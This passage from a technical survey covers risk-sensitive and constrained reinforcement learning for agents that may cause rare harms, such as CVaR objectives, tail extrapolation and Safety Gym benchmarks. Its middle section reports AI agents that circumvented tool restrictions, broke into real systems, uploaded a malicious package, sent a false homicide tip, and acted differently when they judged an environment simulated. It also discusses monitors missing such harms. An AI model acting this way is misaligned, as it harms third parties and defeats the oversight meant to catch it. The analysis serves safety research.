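The remedy starts at α = 1, which is ordinary average-reward training, and lowers α steadily to the target level over the first 80% of training. This lets good episodes shape the policy before the objective narrows to the worst ones. In the maze, however, this change alone led the agent to the short path, because most of training favoured the average. Greenberg and colleagues therefore added a sampler that learns which conditions produce the worst returns and generates more of them. In the maze, those conditions are a guard who is often present and imposes a large penalty. With the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from good episodes, but with both changes it found the long path.

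The storage agent would face the same difficulty. The fast policy has the higher CVaR until α falls to about 0.195, which the schedule reaches roughly two thirds of the way through training. Oversampling would mean building more test projects with missing backups or misleading labels. This is feasible, but designers can only oversample hazards they have thought of.

Other methods learn from every episode. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe return capping, which replaces each return above the best policy's VaR with that VaR and then maximises the average. Their own method uses quantiles, which can be learned step by step from all the data, because CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. Both methods make learning more efficient without changing what counts as a good policy. With returns capped at 0, the storage agent's successes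 and ordinary failures would still score the same.

### When the tail average is a rescaled average

For rare harms, the most important property of CVaR follows from the minimum form for costs. Let C be 1 if an episode destroys data and 0 otherwise, and let the probability p of data loss be below α. For ν between 0 and 1, the expression to minimise is

ν + (p/α)(1 − ν) = p/α + ν(1 − p/α)

Since p/α is below 1, this grows with ν. Values of ν below 0 or above 1 give larger results too. The minimum is therefore at ν = 0, and

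CVaR_α(C) = p/α

The worst 5% of episodes include every harmful one, and the rest of that 5% are harmless. The CVaR of the cost is 0.4 for the fast policy and 0.02 for the careful one, which is 20 times their loss rates. A limit of 0.1 on this CVaR allows the same policies as a limit of 0.5% on average harm, so the best policy is the same and only the multiplier changes scale. If p is above α, CVaR is 1, so it is the same for a policy that destroys data in 6% of episodes as for one that does so in 60%.

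If fewer than a fraction α of episodes have any cost, CVaR is the average cost divided by α, even when costs are graded by severity. Suppose one policy loses 10 files in 1% of episodes and another loses 1,000 files in 0.01%. Both lose 0.1 files per episode on average, and both have a CVaR of 2 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.001 their CVaRs differ (10 and 100), but then only one episode in a thousand can contribute to the gradient.

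Graded severity helps when costs are common and vary in size. Losing five files in every episode and losing 48,000 files once in 9,600 episodes both average five files per episode, but their CVaRs at α = 0.05 are 5 and 100. Cost models that score every response for harm produce common costs of varying size, because almost no response scores exactly zero.

CVaR can also help when reward and harm enter a single return, and in the running example it reversed the ranking of the fast and careful policies. But that example has only three possible outcomes, so a larger penalty for data loss would do the same job. As long as data losses occur in fewer than 5% of episodes, and all failures together in more than 5%, CVaR equals −100p, where p is the rate of data loss. If a designer adds 0.1 × CVaR to the average return to keep the agent useful, the only effect is to raise the penalty for a data loss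 from 5 to 15. CVaR does more than a larger penalty when returns take many values, for example because they also include the cloud bill and the hours of repair work. The worst 5% of episodes then includes different kinds of trouble, and the mix changes as the policy learns.

### Decisions partway through an episode

CVaR is measured over whole episodes, but an agent acts step by step, which creates a problem called time inconsistency. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines a plan as time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and still optimal at each later stage, once the agent knows what has happened so far.

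Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. An action gives a reward of 2 with 90% probability and otherwise leads to a second choice. The safe option gives 0, and the risky one gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%. At the start, a plan to take the safe option has a CVaR of 0, while a plan to take the risky one has a CVaR of (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, so the risky plan is better. But a decision maker who recalculates CVaR at the second choice gets −2 for the risky option and 0 for the safe one, and switches to the safe option.

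One fix is to keep using the evaluation made at the start. Judged from the start, every path to the second choice is already in the worst 10%, so the agent should compare the options there by their plain averages, 0.7 and 0. Holding η fixed has the same effect. An agent certain to finish below η maximises its average return, while an agent above η guards against falling below it.

To follow such a plan, the agent has to know how far it is from the threshold. The usual method, proposed by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, adds the running return to the state, so the best action depends only on the current situation and this return. The method also produces a very sparse training signal, because the reward is zero until the end, when the agent receives the whole shortfall below η. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) instead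 gives each step the change in the shortfall that it caused. If η is 0 and a deletion at call 240 costs 5, the agent receives −5 at call 240 rather than after the last call. This works only if the environment registers the loss when it happens.

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that the extra number is unnecessary when the agent decides only when to stop and the payoff depends only on the time and the current state. The storage agent is similar in one respect. If its whole reward arrives after the last call, its running return is zero until then and contains no information.

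Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency in another way. It applies CVaR to the last step, then to the step before it with that CVaR as the outcome, and so on back to the start:

CVaR[r₁ + CVaR[r₂ + CVaR[r₃ + …]]]

This gives a recursion over steps and a time-consistent plan, but it can weigh unlikely disasters far too heavily. Suppose the storage agent destroys data only if it misreads a label, the disk turns out to hold the only copy, and the recovery tool then fails. Each event has a 5% probability given the ones before it, so all three happen in 0.0125% of episodes. If those episodes score −5 and all others score 0, the CVaR over whole episodes at α = 0.05 is only −0.0125. The nested CVaR is −5, as though the disaster were certain, because the worst 5% at each stage consists entirely of the bad branch.

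Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a simulated grid with a pit of lava along the bottom. The agent received +3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling in. At α = 0.18, the committed agent headed right from everywhere, even from the row next to the lava. The agent that recalculated CVaR at each step headed right but turned back if it slipped downwards. The nested agent gave up on the right exit at the start.

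Recalculating CVaR at each step optimises neither the CVaR of whole episodes nor the nested version, according to a result by Lim and Malik that Muni and colleagues cite, though it is easy to implement with a critic that predicts a distribution. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study another option for systems that run continuously, the CVaR of a single step's cost, in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*. They caution that this measure doesn't distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. For example, ten destructive commands in one project would count the same as one in each of ten projects.

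### Distributional critics

A distributional critic can supply the tail estimates that these methods need. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced the common design, in which the critic outputs N numbers, each representing an equal share of the return distribution. The i-th number estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/2N, so with N = 200 the lowest five estimate the quantiles at 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25%, 1.75% and 2.25%.

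Each number learns through quantile regression. For level τ, a prediction θ and an observed return z, the loss is

τ(z − θ) if z is at least θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if z is below θ

At τ = 0.05, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as much per unit of error as one that is too low. The average loss is therefore smallest when 5% of returns fall below the prediction. To avoid waiting for the episode to end, training usually replaces z with the next reward plus one of the critic's own predictions for the following step.

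CVaR is then the average of the lowest αN numbers. At the start of an episode under the fast policy, an ideal critic with N = 200 has four numbers at −5 and the next six at 0, which gives the correct value of −2.0. Under the careful policy, the lowest level, 0.25%, is above the 0.1% loss rate, so all ten numbers are 0 and the critic's CVaR estimate is also 0. With N = 1,000, one of the lowest 50 numbers would be −5, giving the correct CVaR of −0.1.

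Giving the critic more numbers doesn't help if the training data contain no losses. Each update pulls those numbers towards an observed return or the critic's own predictions for later steps, so if no episode destroyed data, no update pulls any of them to −5. A neural network may carry a low estimate over from one project to a similar one, but it has no basis for predicting a kind of loss that never occurred in training.

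Even when a few losses occur, the estimates are rough. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) measures how hard a quantile is to estimate by multiplying its level by the sample size. For the 0.1% quantile and 400 episodes, the product is 0.4, less than one observation. The sampling error of learned return quantiles is still poorly understood, according to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A distributional critic does not prevent blindness to success either, since Greenberg and colleagues found similar limits in distributional methods.

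### Extrapolating from moderate to extreme losses

Extreme value theory estimates rare, large losses from more common, moderate ones. *Extremal Quantile Regression* cites a study by Jansen and de Vries, who concluded that the size of the 1987 stock market crash was predictable from earlier data.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use the peaks-over-threshold method. It chooses a fairly high loss u, takes all episodes whose loss X exceeds u, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Let s be the probability of exceeding u divided by α. Then, for ξ other than 0,

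CVaR_α(X) ≈ u + (σ / (1 − ξ)) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ)

Suppose the storage agent's loss is the hours needed to repair the damage, and 50 of 1,000 episodes need more than 10. Fitting the excesses over 10 hours gives σ = 8 and ξ = 0.25. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, s = 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, and the estimated mean loss is about 91 hours. A direct estimate would use only the single worst episode. The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, however. With ξ = 0.4 and the same σ, the estimate rises to about 149 hours, and 50 excesses are too few to estimate ξ precisely.

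For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach the generalised Pareto form as u rises, but nothing guarantees that a given u is high enough. A low u gives a poor fit, and a high one leaves too few episodes to fit. The shape must be below 1 for CVaR to be finite, and below 1/2 for the simplest fitting method to work. The method's most important assumption is that the largest losses continue the pattern of the moderate ones. That is plausible for price movements, but a software agent's moderate losses might come from deleting caches that take time to rebuild, and its extreme losses from mistaking a production database for a test copy. Even many episodes with deleted caches would then be of little help in estimating the risk of the database error.

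Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural-network policies. When a statistical test rejects the fit at every candidate threshold, training falls back on ordinary sampled CVaR. They stress that passing the test doesn't prove the tail has the assumed form. They trained policies to hedge a financial option, with CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes as the objective. Under ordinary market conditions, the policies did about as well as those trained on sampled CVaR. In the most extreme 0.1% of market scenarios, the average hedging error fell from 17.49 to 10.03. They caution that this doesn't show an equal reduction in overall risk.

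Their training method would not carry over directly to a language-model agent because it requires the loss in each simulated episode to change smoothly with the policy's weights, as a hedging error does. A small change in an agent's weights alters the chance that it deletes a disk but not the damage the deletion does. The earlier version by Davar and colleagues avoids this requirement by changing one parameter at a time and running a new batch of episodes for each, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

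Extrapolating in the critic is more promising. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the tail of the critic's predicted returns. *EX-DRL* (2024) keeps learned quantiles for ordinary outcomes and trains the extreme quantiles on samples from a fitted tail. An agent could then learn from the critic's estimates even if the damage is not a smooth function of the agent's weights.

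Neither version helps with a yes-or-no cost, because every harmful episode then exceeds the threshold by the same amount. The excesses have zero variance, and the simplest estimate of ξ divides by that variance. Engineers would first have to grade the severity of each loss, and the extrapolation would depend on the grades they chose.

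## Observed rates of agent harm, and how many cases training can see

With either constraints or tail objectives, an agent learns from harmful episodes, so the value of these methods depends on how many such episodes training produces. Developers have published figures on their own agents that give a rough idea of how often harm occurs.

### What developers have counted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took without being asked. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. No rate can be calculated from these cases because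 Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

An earlier assessment, which Anthropic published in September 2026, does let us estimate rough rates. It covers four more serious incidents, spread over seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in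 bulk and deleted records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on in its cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 and switched off the safeguards included in general release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

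| Where the count comes from | Runs or transcripts | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access in Anthropic's wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

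The last two rates describe the same seven runs but differ by a factor of about 50. The wider pool includes many transcripts without internet access, where this harm could not have happened, so its rate is a poor guide to the risk an online agent poses. The rate of 1 in 5 comes from only 43 runs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. None of these rates describe ordinary customer use, where Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to arise.

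Some figures come from monitoring rather than from searches after an incident. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that fewer than 0.01% of completions (stretches of model output) circumvented a restriction and fewer than 0.0002% transferred data without authorisation. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one episode. If an episode has 300 completions and the events are independent, 0.01% per completion becomes 3% per episode, and 0.0002% becomes 0.06%. The real shares of episodes are probably lower, because one bad episode can contain several such completions.

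IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of episodes, and that no episode reached the highest severity level. The latest version of the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending.

Other cases took far longer to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip on July 18, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. OpenAI also disclosed four more incidents in October, two of them rated "critical", months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).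 In September it had disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties and that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

### Missed harms and false alarms

All these counts exclude incidents that the search or the monitor missed, and those misses are not random. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

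Training penalizes an agent only for the harms that the monitor detects. If the monitor catches half of all data losses, an agent trained to keep detected losses to 0.5% of episodes actually destroys data in 1% of them. The gap can also grow during training, because the agent is not discouraged from causing harms that the monitor misses.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If an agent does harm in 1 of 10,000 episodes, exactly its budget, and a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless episodes, the monitor raises about ten false alarms for every real harm. The measured rate is then about eleven times the budget, and the multiplier keeps rising until the agent gives up whatever sets off the monitor, including safe and useful work. Finding rare events also takes a lot of filtering. In Anthropic's wider search, the first stage passed on 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then had to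 review all of them to find the same seven runs.

A definition of harm can also miss a harmful action. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A cost function copied from those rules might well have scored the false tip as harmless.

### Harms per batch

Suppose the storage agent has improved and now destroys data in 1 of 10,000 episodes. The chance that a training batch of 1,024 episodes contains no data loss is

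(1 − 0.0001)^1024 ≈ 0.90

so about nine batches in ten offer no example of the harm that the budget is supposed to limit.

Verifying a low rate also takes a lot of data. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless episodes in a row is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches 3. So after n episodes without harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n (the rule of three). For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 harmless episodes, or 29 batches. If one harmful episode occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Long tasks add a lot of running time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and 30,000 episodes of ten hours would take 34 years in total, although machines can run many at once.

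The rule assumes a fixed policy. Training changes the policy after every batch, so 29 clean batches from a training run come from 29 different policies and don't certify the last one.

Large monitored populations give much tighter bounds on the rate of harm. If monitoring found no event of the highest severity in ten million episodes by OpenAI's coding agents, the rate is below 3 in 10 million, provided that the monitor would have caught every case. If it catches only one in ten, the bound rises to 3 in a million.

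Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. If harm occurs at rate p, the relative error of the rate observed over n episodes is about 1/√(pn), so an estimate accurate to 10% requires about 100 harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million episodes.

### Risk and credit over hundreds of steps

Small risks add up over a long episode. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step becomes

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500 ≈ 0.5%

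over 500 steps, which uses up the storage agent's original budget. Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Showing that the risk per step is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean steps, and that is 600 episodes of 500 steps, the same number that the rule of three requires for a limit of 0.5% per episode.

Discounting gives late harms little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for 0.7% of its size. If the 0.5% budget applied to discounted cost, an agent could destroy data at step 500 in three quarters of its episodes and still comply. For a cost at step 500 to keep half its weight, the discount factor must be about 0.9986. Costs in a finite episode don't need a discount, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave it out of their experiments. But their bound on how far one policy update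 can overshoot the cost limit relies on discounting, and it grows to infinity as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the updates shrink to match.

When a batch does contain a loss, basic GRPO penalises all 500 actions in the episode where it occurred equally, and the actions that didn't cause the loss recover only because they also appear in harmless episodes. Suppose the storage agent skips the backup check in 1% of episodes, skipping raises its success rate by saving time, and 1 skip in 100 destroys data. Each batch then contains about ten episodes with a skip, and in about nine batches out of ten, none of those skips destroys data. Training makes skipping more likely in those nine batches and less likely in the tenth.

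A large enough λ can in principle make the one penalty outweigh the nine gains, but PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses, removes the incentive to change an action's probability much in one batch. If each of the nine clean batches raises the probability of a skip by 5% and the bad batch lowers it by 20%, skipping is still about 24% more common after ten batches, and raising λ further barely helps. A cost critic could instead assign more of the expected harm to the skip itself, but it would have to learn this from about one bad episode in every ten batches.

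### Noise in the multiplier

Rare harms also make the dual update erratic. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, a batch with no losses lowers λ by 0.0001η. A batch with one loss has a measured harm rate of 1 in 1,024, almost ten times the budget, and raises λ by 0.00088η. If η is 10,000, λ falls by 1 in most rounds and jumps by 8.8 in about one round in ten.

When an agent's harm rate is exactly on budget, the falls and jumps in λ cancel out on average, but a long run of clean batches can still occur by chance. Starting from λ = 20, there is a 13% chance that the next 20 batches are all clean, which takes λ to zero. Training then applies no penalty for data loss, even though the agent's true harm rate never fell below the budget.

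Real changes in behaviour are hard to tell from this noise. If the harm rate doubles to 1 in 5,000, λ drifts up by 1 per batch on average, while chance moves it about 4.4 in either direction. The accumulated drift takes about 78 batches, or 80,000 episodes, to reach twice the accumulated noise.

A smaller η shrinks the jumps but slows the drift in the same proportion. Engineers could average the harm rate over the last 30 batches, but λ would then depend partly on policies up to 30 updates old. An agent exactly on budget would also still produce only about three losses in that window, and often just one or as many as five. The proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller damp oscillations when costs are frequent, but here they would respond to each isolated loss and then drop back.

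Prashanth's method learns VaR, CVaR, the policy and the multiplier λ at the same time, each more slowly than the one before. The policy therefore trains against a nearly constant λ, and λ averages over many episodes. This is enough to prove that training eventually converges, but the proof doesn't give the number of episodes needed.

### Estimating risk from mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess look for an estimator that uses more of the data. Their problem is a chance constraint, P(C > h) ≤ δ, for an episode's cost C and a level h. The direct method counts the episodes above h. A stricter alternative limits the CVaR of the cost over the worst fraction δ of episodes. Their own method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

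P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting t = h − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

(1/δ − 1) · σ² ≤ (h − μ)²

with the extra condition that μ is no greater than h. At δ = 0.02, the average cost has to lie seven standard deviations below h. About two would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, so the agent gives up some reward in exchange for a limit that holds whatever the distribution's shape.

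The payoff is a steadier estimate. Tangri and Calliess compare the methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For N episodes, it is proportional to

- 1/(pN) for counting, where p is the probability that the cost exceeds h
- 1/(δN) for CVaR
- 1/(fN) for Cantelli, where f is the share of episodes with any cost at all

The products pN, δN and fN act as effective sample sizes, roughly the number of episodes that contribute to each estimate. With 1,024 episodes and both p and δ at 1 in 10,000, counting and CVaR each have an effective sample of about 0.1 episodes. If every episode has some cost, for instance because a cost model scores each one, the Cantelli estimate has an effective sample of 1,024. Tangri and Calliess also measured relative variance in a small simulated grid where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. As δ shrank,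 it grew for counting and CVaR but stayed flat for the Cantelli estimate.

The advantage depends on frequent costs, which Tangri and Calliess list as a limitation. Their proof excludes a cost that is 1 for data loss and 0 otherwise, but the formulas give the result for that case. Every episode with a cost is harmful, so f equals p, and counting and Cantelli have the same effective sample size. The cost has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so Cantelli's inequality relies on the same count of data losses as the direct method. CVaR does not help either, because it reduces to p/α. The Cantelli version can even be worse than counting, because it is still conservative but its estimate is no steadier. With h = 0.5, it tightens a 0.5% limit on data loss to about 0.125%.

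Engineers could make nonzero costs more frequent by also assigning a cost to near misses, such as deletions without a backup check. If 1% of episodes contain one, each batch has about ten examples on average instead of 0.1. However, limiting skipped checks controls data loss only while the two remain correlated, and an agent can learn to run the check and ignore the result.

### Training on dangerous scenarios

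The main remedy is to oversample dangerous situations in training, as Greenberg and colleagues did in their maze. Tests can produce harm at high rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in coding sessions started from prewritten text, Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 40–48% of the time. In an Anthropic cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models in about 30%.

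Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the storage agent's real tasks is dangerous, perhaps because the disks have no labels and no backups. The agent destroys data in 10% of these tasks and never in the others, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A batch of 1,024 dangerous tasks would produce about 102 losses, enough to estimate this 10% rate to within about a tenth of its true value.

The budget now applies to a different set of tasks, so the limit has to be converted. Since an estimated 1 in 1,000 real tasks is dangerous, the equivalent limit on the dangerous tasks alone is 0.0001 / 0.001 = 10%. Keeping the limit at 1 in 10,000 would require a thousandfold reduction in losses, which the agent could most easily achieve by declining those tasks and anything that resembles them. The conversion depends on the estimate of how common dangerous tasks are. If they actually make up 1 in 100 real tasks, an agent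 that just meets the 10% limit destroys data ten times as often as its owner intended.

Importance weights make the conversion for each episode. An episode's weight is the share of its kind of task in deployment divided by the share in training. If half the batch consists of dangerous tasks, each of those gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary task gets a weight of about 2. The batch contains about 51 losses, and

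51 × 0.002 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0001

which is the deployed harm rate, now with a relative error of about 13%. Matching that precision with tasks at their natural frequency would take more than half a million episodes. The budget and λ also keep their original meaning, because the weighted estimate refers to deployment.

Estimates of harm outside the chosen scenarios remain as noisy as before. A single loss on an ordinary task counts 1,000 times as much as one on a dangerous task and adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the budget. Hazards outside those scenarios are easy to overlook. Before its incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

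Weighting individual actions is much harder than weighting whole tasks, which requires only the tasks' frequencies. Engineers could let a deliberately reckless copy of the agent cause the harms, then weight each episode by how likely the real agent would be to take the same actions, relative to the copy. The weight is a product over all actions in the episode, so a 2% difference in the probability of every action can compound to a factor of about 20,000 over 500 actions. A few episodes would then dominate the estimate. Prashanth's heuristic would have the same problem in long episodes.

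### Agents that recognise the test

Even with correct weights, the estimate is reliable only if the agent behaves in a constructed scenario as it would in the same situation in real use. If the storage agent learns to recognise constructed scenarios, it might destroy data in 1% of them but still in 10% of the real ones. The weighted estimate would then be 1 in 100,000 while the deployed rate stayed at 1 in 10,000. The multiplier would fall, and a larger batch would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

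Anthropic's experiments give some reason to worry about this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since that was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. During the original incidents, an internal research model concluded that the real internet was a full replica, attacked a target and stopped once it recognised the error. But in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking. Mythos 5 responded even less to evidence that the environment was real. Clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

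There is also some evidence that constructed scenarios help. Anthropic found that adding alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It measured this on an evaluation it had kept out of training, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests, though not necessarily to real use.

Scenarios that begin from real transcripts should be harder to recognise. Anthropic's reruns suggest how to build them, because a single incident can yield many continuations from the same history, some harmful and some not. Restarting partway through a transcript would also help with credit assignment. If the storage agent restarts at step 230 and deletes the wrong disk at step 240, credit has to be assigned across ten actions instead of 240. But real incidents are few, and an agent trained on variations of seven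 runs could learn to avoid those particular targets and tools without becoming more careful elsewhere.

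## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Constrained reinforcement learning became known through experiments on simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which became the standard test. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. It must avoid hazards (marked circles on the ground), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The robot is Point, which turns and drives with two motors; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs with twelve joints. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

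Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1, regardless of what the robot touched. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so a robot may make unsafe contact on up to 2.5% of its steps on average. Most later work has kept that budget.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known method at the time was Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues had introduced in 2017. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still calls it a landmark. The Lagrangian method lets the policy go over budget and then raises the price of harm, whereas CPO tries to keep every single update within the budget. Each update has five steps:

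1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, measure the average cost, and train one critic for reward and another for cost.
2. Use the critics' advantages to predict the reward and cost of policies close to the current one.
3. Among the policies within a small KL divergence δ of the current one, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. Simplified formulas for reward, cost and divergence make this quick to solve for a neural network.
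4. If no policy that close fits the budget, ignore the reward and reduce the predicted cost as far as possible.
5. Check the chosen step without the simplified formulas, and shrink it until the limits hold.

CPO thus works out the price of harm afresh at every update. Its guarantee says that the new policy's average cost exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and m is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400m. Even a modest m of 0.1 allows an overshoot of 140, although discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. With those settings the guarantee rules out nothing. It also assumes perfect critics, as Tangri and Calliess point out.

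Ray and colleagues compared CPO with plain Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, an older relative of PPO that limits the KL divergence of each update. The table gives their results relative to unconstrained PPO, so an excess of 0.59 means that a method's overshoot was 41% smaller than PPO's.

| Method | Excess over budget, all 18 tasks | Return, all 18 tasks | Return, Point only | Return, Doggo only |
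|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the Lagrangian methods stayed roughly within the constraint limit, but CPO did not. This contradicted the 2017 CPO paper, which Achiam also worked on. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original version had used, tuned every method by hand, and ran each method only three times per environment, with different random seeds.

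Complying with the constraints cut the Lagrangian methods' return to between a quarter and a third of the unconstrained return, and the Doggo robot earned no return under PPO-Lagrangian. Doggo learned to walk under PPO when there was no constraint, so the failure comes from having to learn to walk and to avoid obstacles at the same time.

### Benchmarks since 2019

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite with more robots, camera input and tasks that reward a robot for speed but impose a speed limit. They ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. The speed tasks were fairly easy, and PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% on them while giving up 45% of the reward. Navigation was harder. By their figures, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each did so on 8, so only PPO-Lagrangian kept the advantage that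 Lagrangian methods had shown in 2019. A PID-controlled multiplier stayed within the limit on 9 tasks, although it spent less of its training far above the limit. On half of the 14 tasks where PPO-Lagrangian complied, it earned less than 15% of PPO's return.

Small differences in code can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the task in which the Point robot must reach goals, with final costs of 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark with other robot types, again found Lagrangian methods safest overall and CPO-style methods better at keeping reward. With robot arms, though, the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task.

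Recent papers still use simulated control tasks. *CSPO* (2026) compares a new method with PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and CPO, all from 2020 or earlier, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) made the box-pushing tasks stricter by setting the budget to 0, then moved the trained policy to a real robot that pushes a box around obstacles.

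### Methods that do not put a price on harm

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. For a robot with continuous controls, the replacement is commonly the nearest action that a model predicts to be safe. An action mask instead removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), the agent also predicts danger before acting. It received 40 reward and safety samples in advance, learned how its distance readings related to hazards, and reached the goal in a Safety Gym task without taking any unsafe actions. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods took unsafe actions while learning the same task.

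That works because distance to a hazard predicts danger. The storage agent's equivalent is a backup check before every deletion. It's much harder to write a rule that would have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending a false murder tip through an ordinary web form.

Recovery methods add a second policy, trained only to return the robot to safety, which takes over when a critic predicts trouble. They suit a robot that can still brake or turn away. For a software agent, the second policy has to take over before an irreversible command, so the method depends entirely on the critic's prediction.

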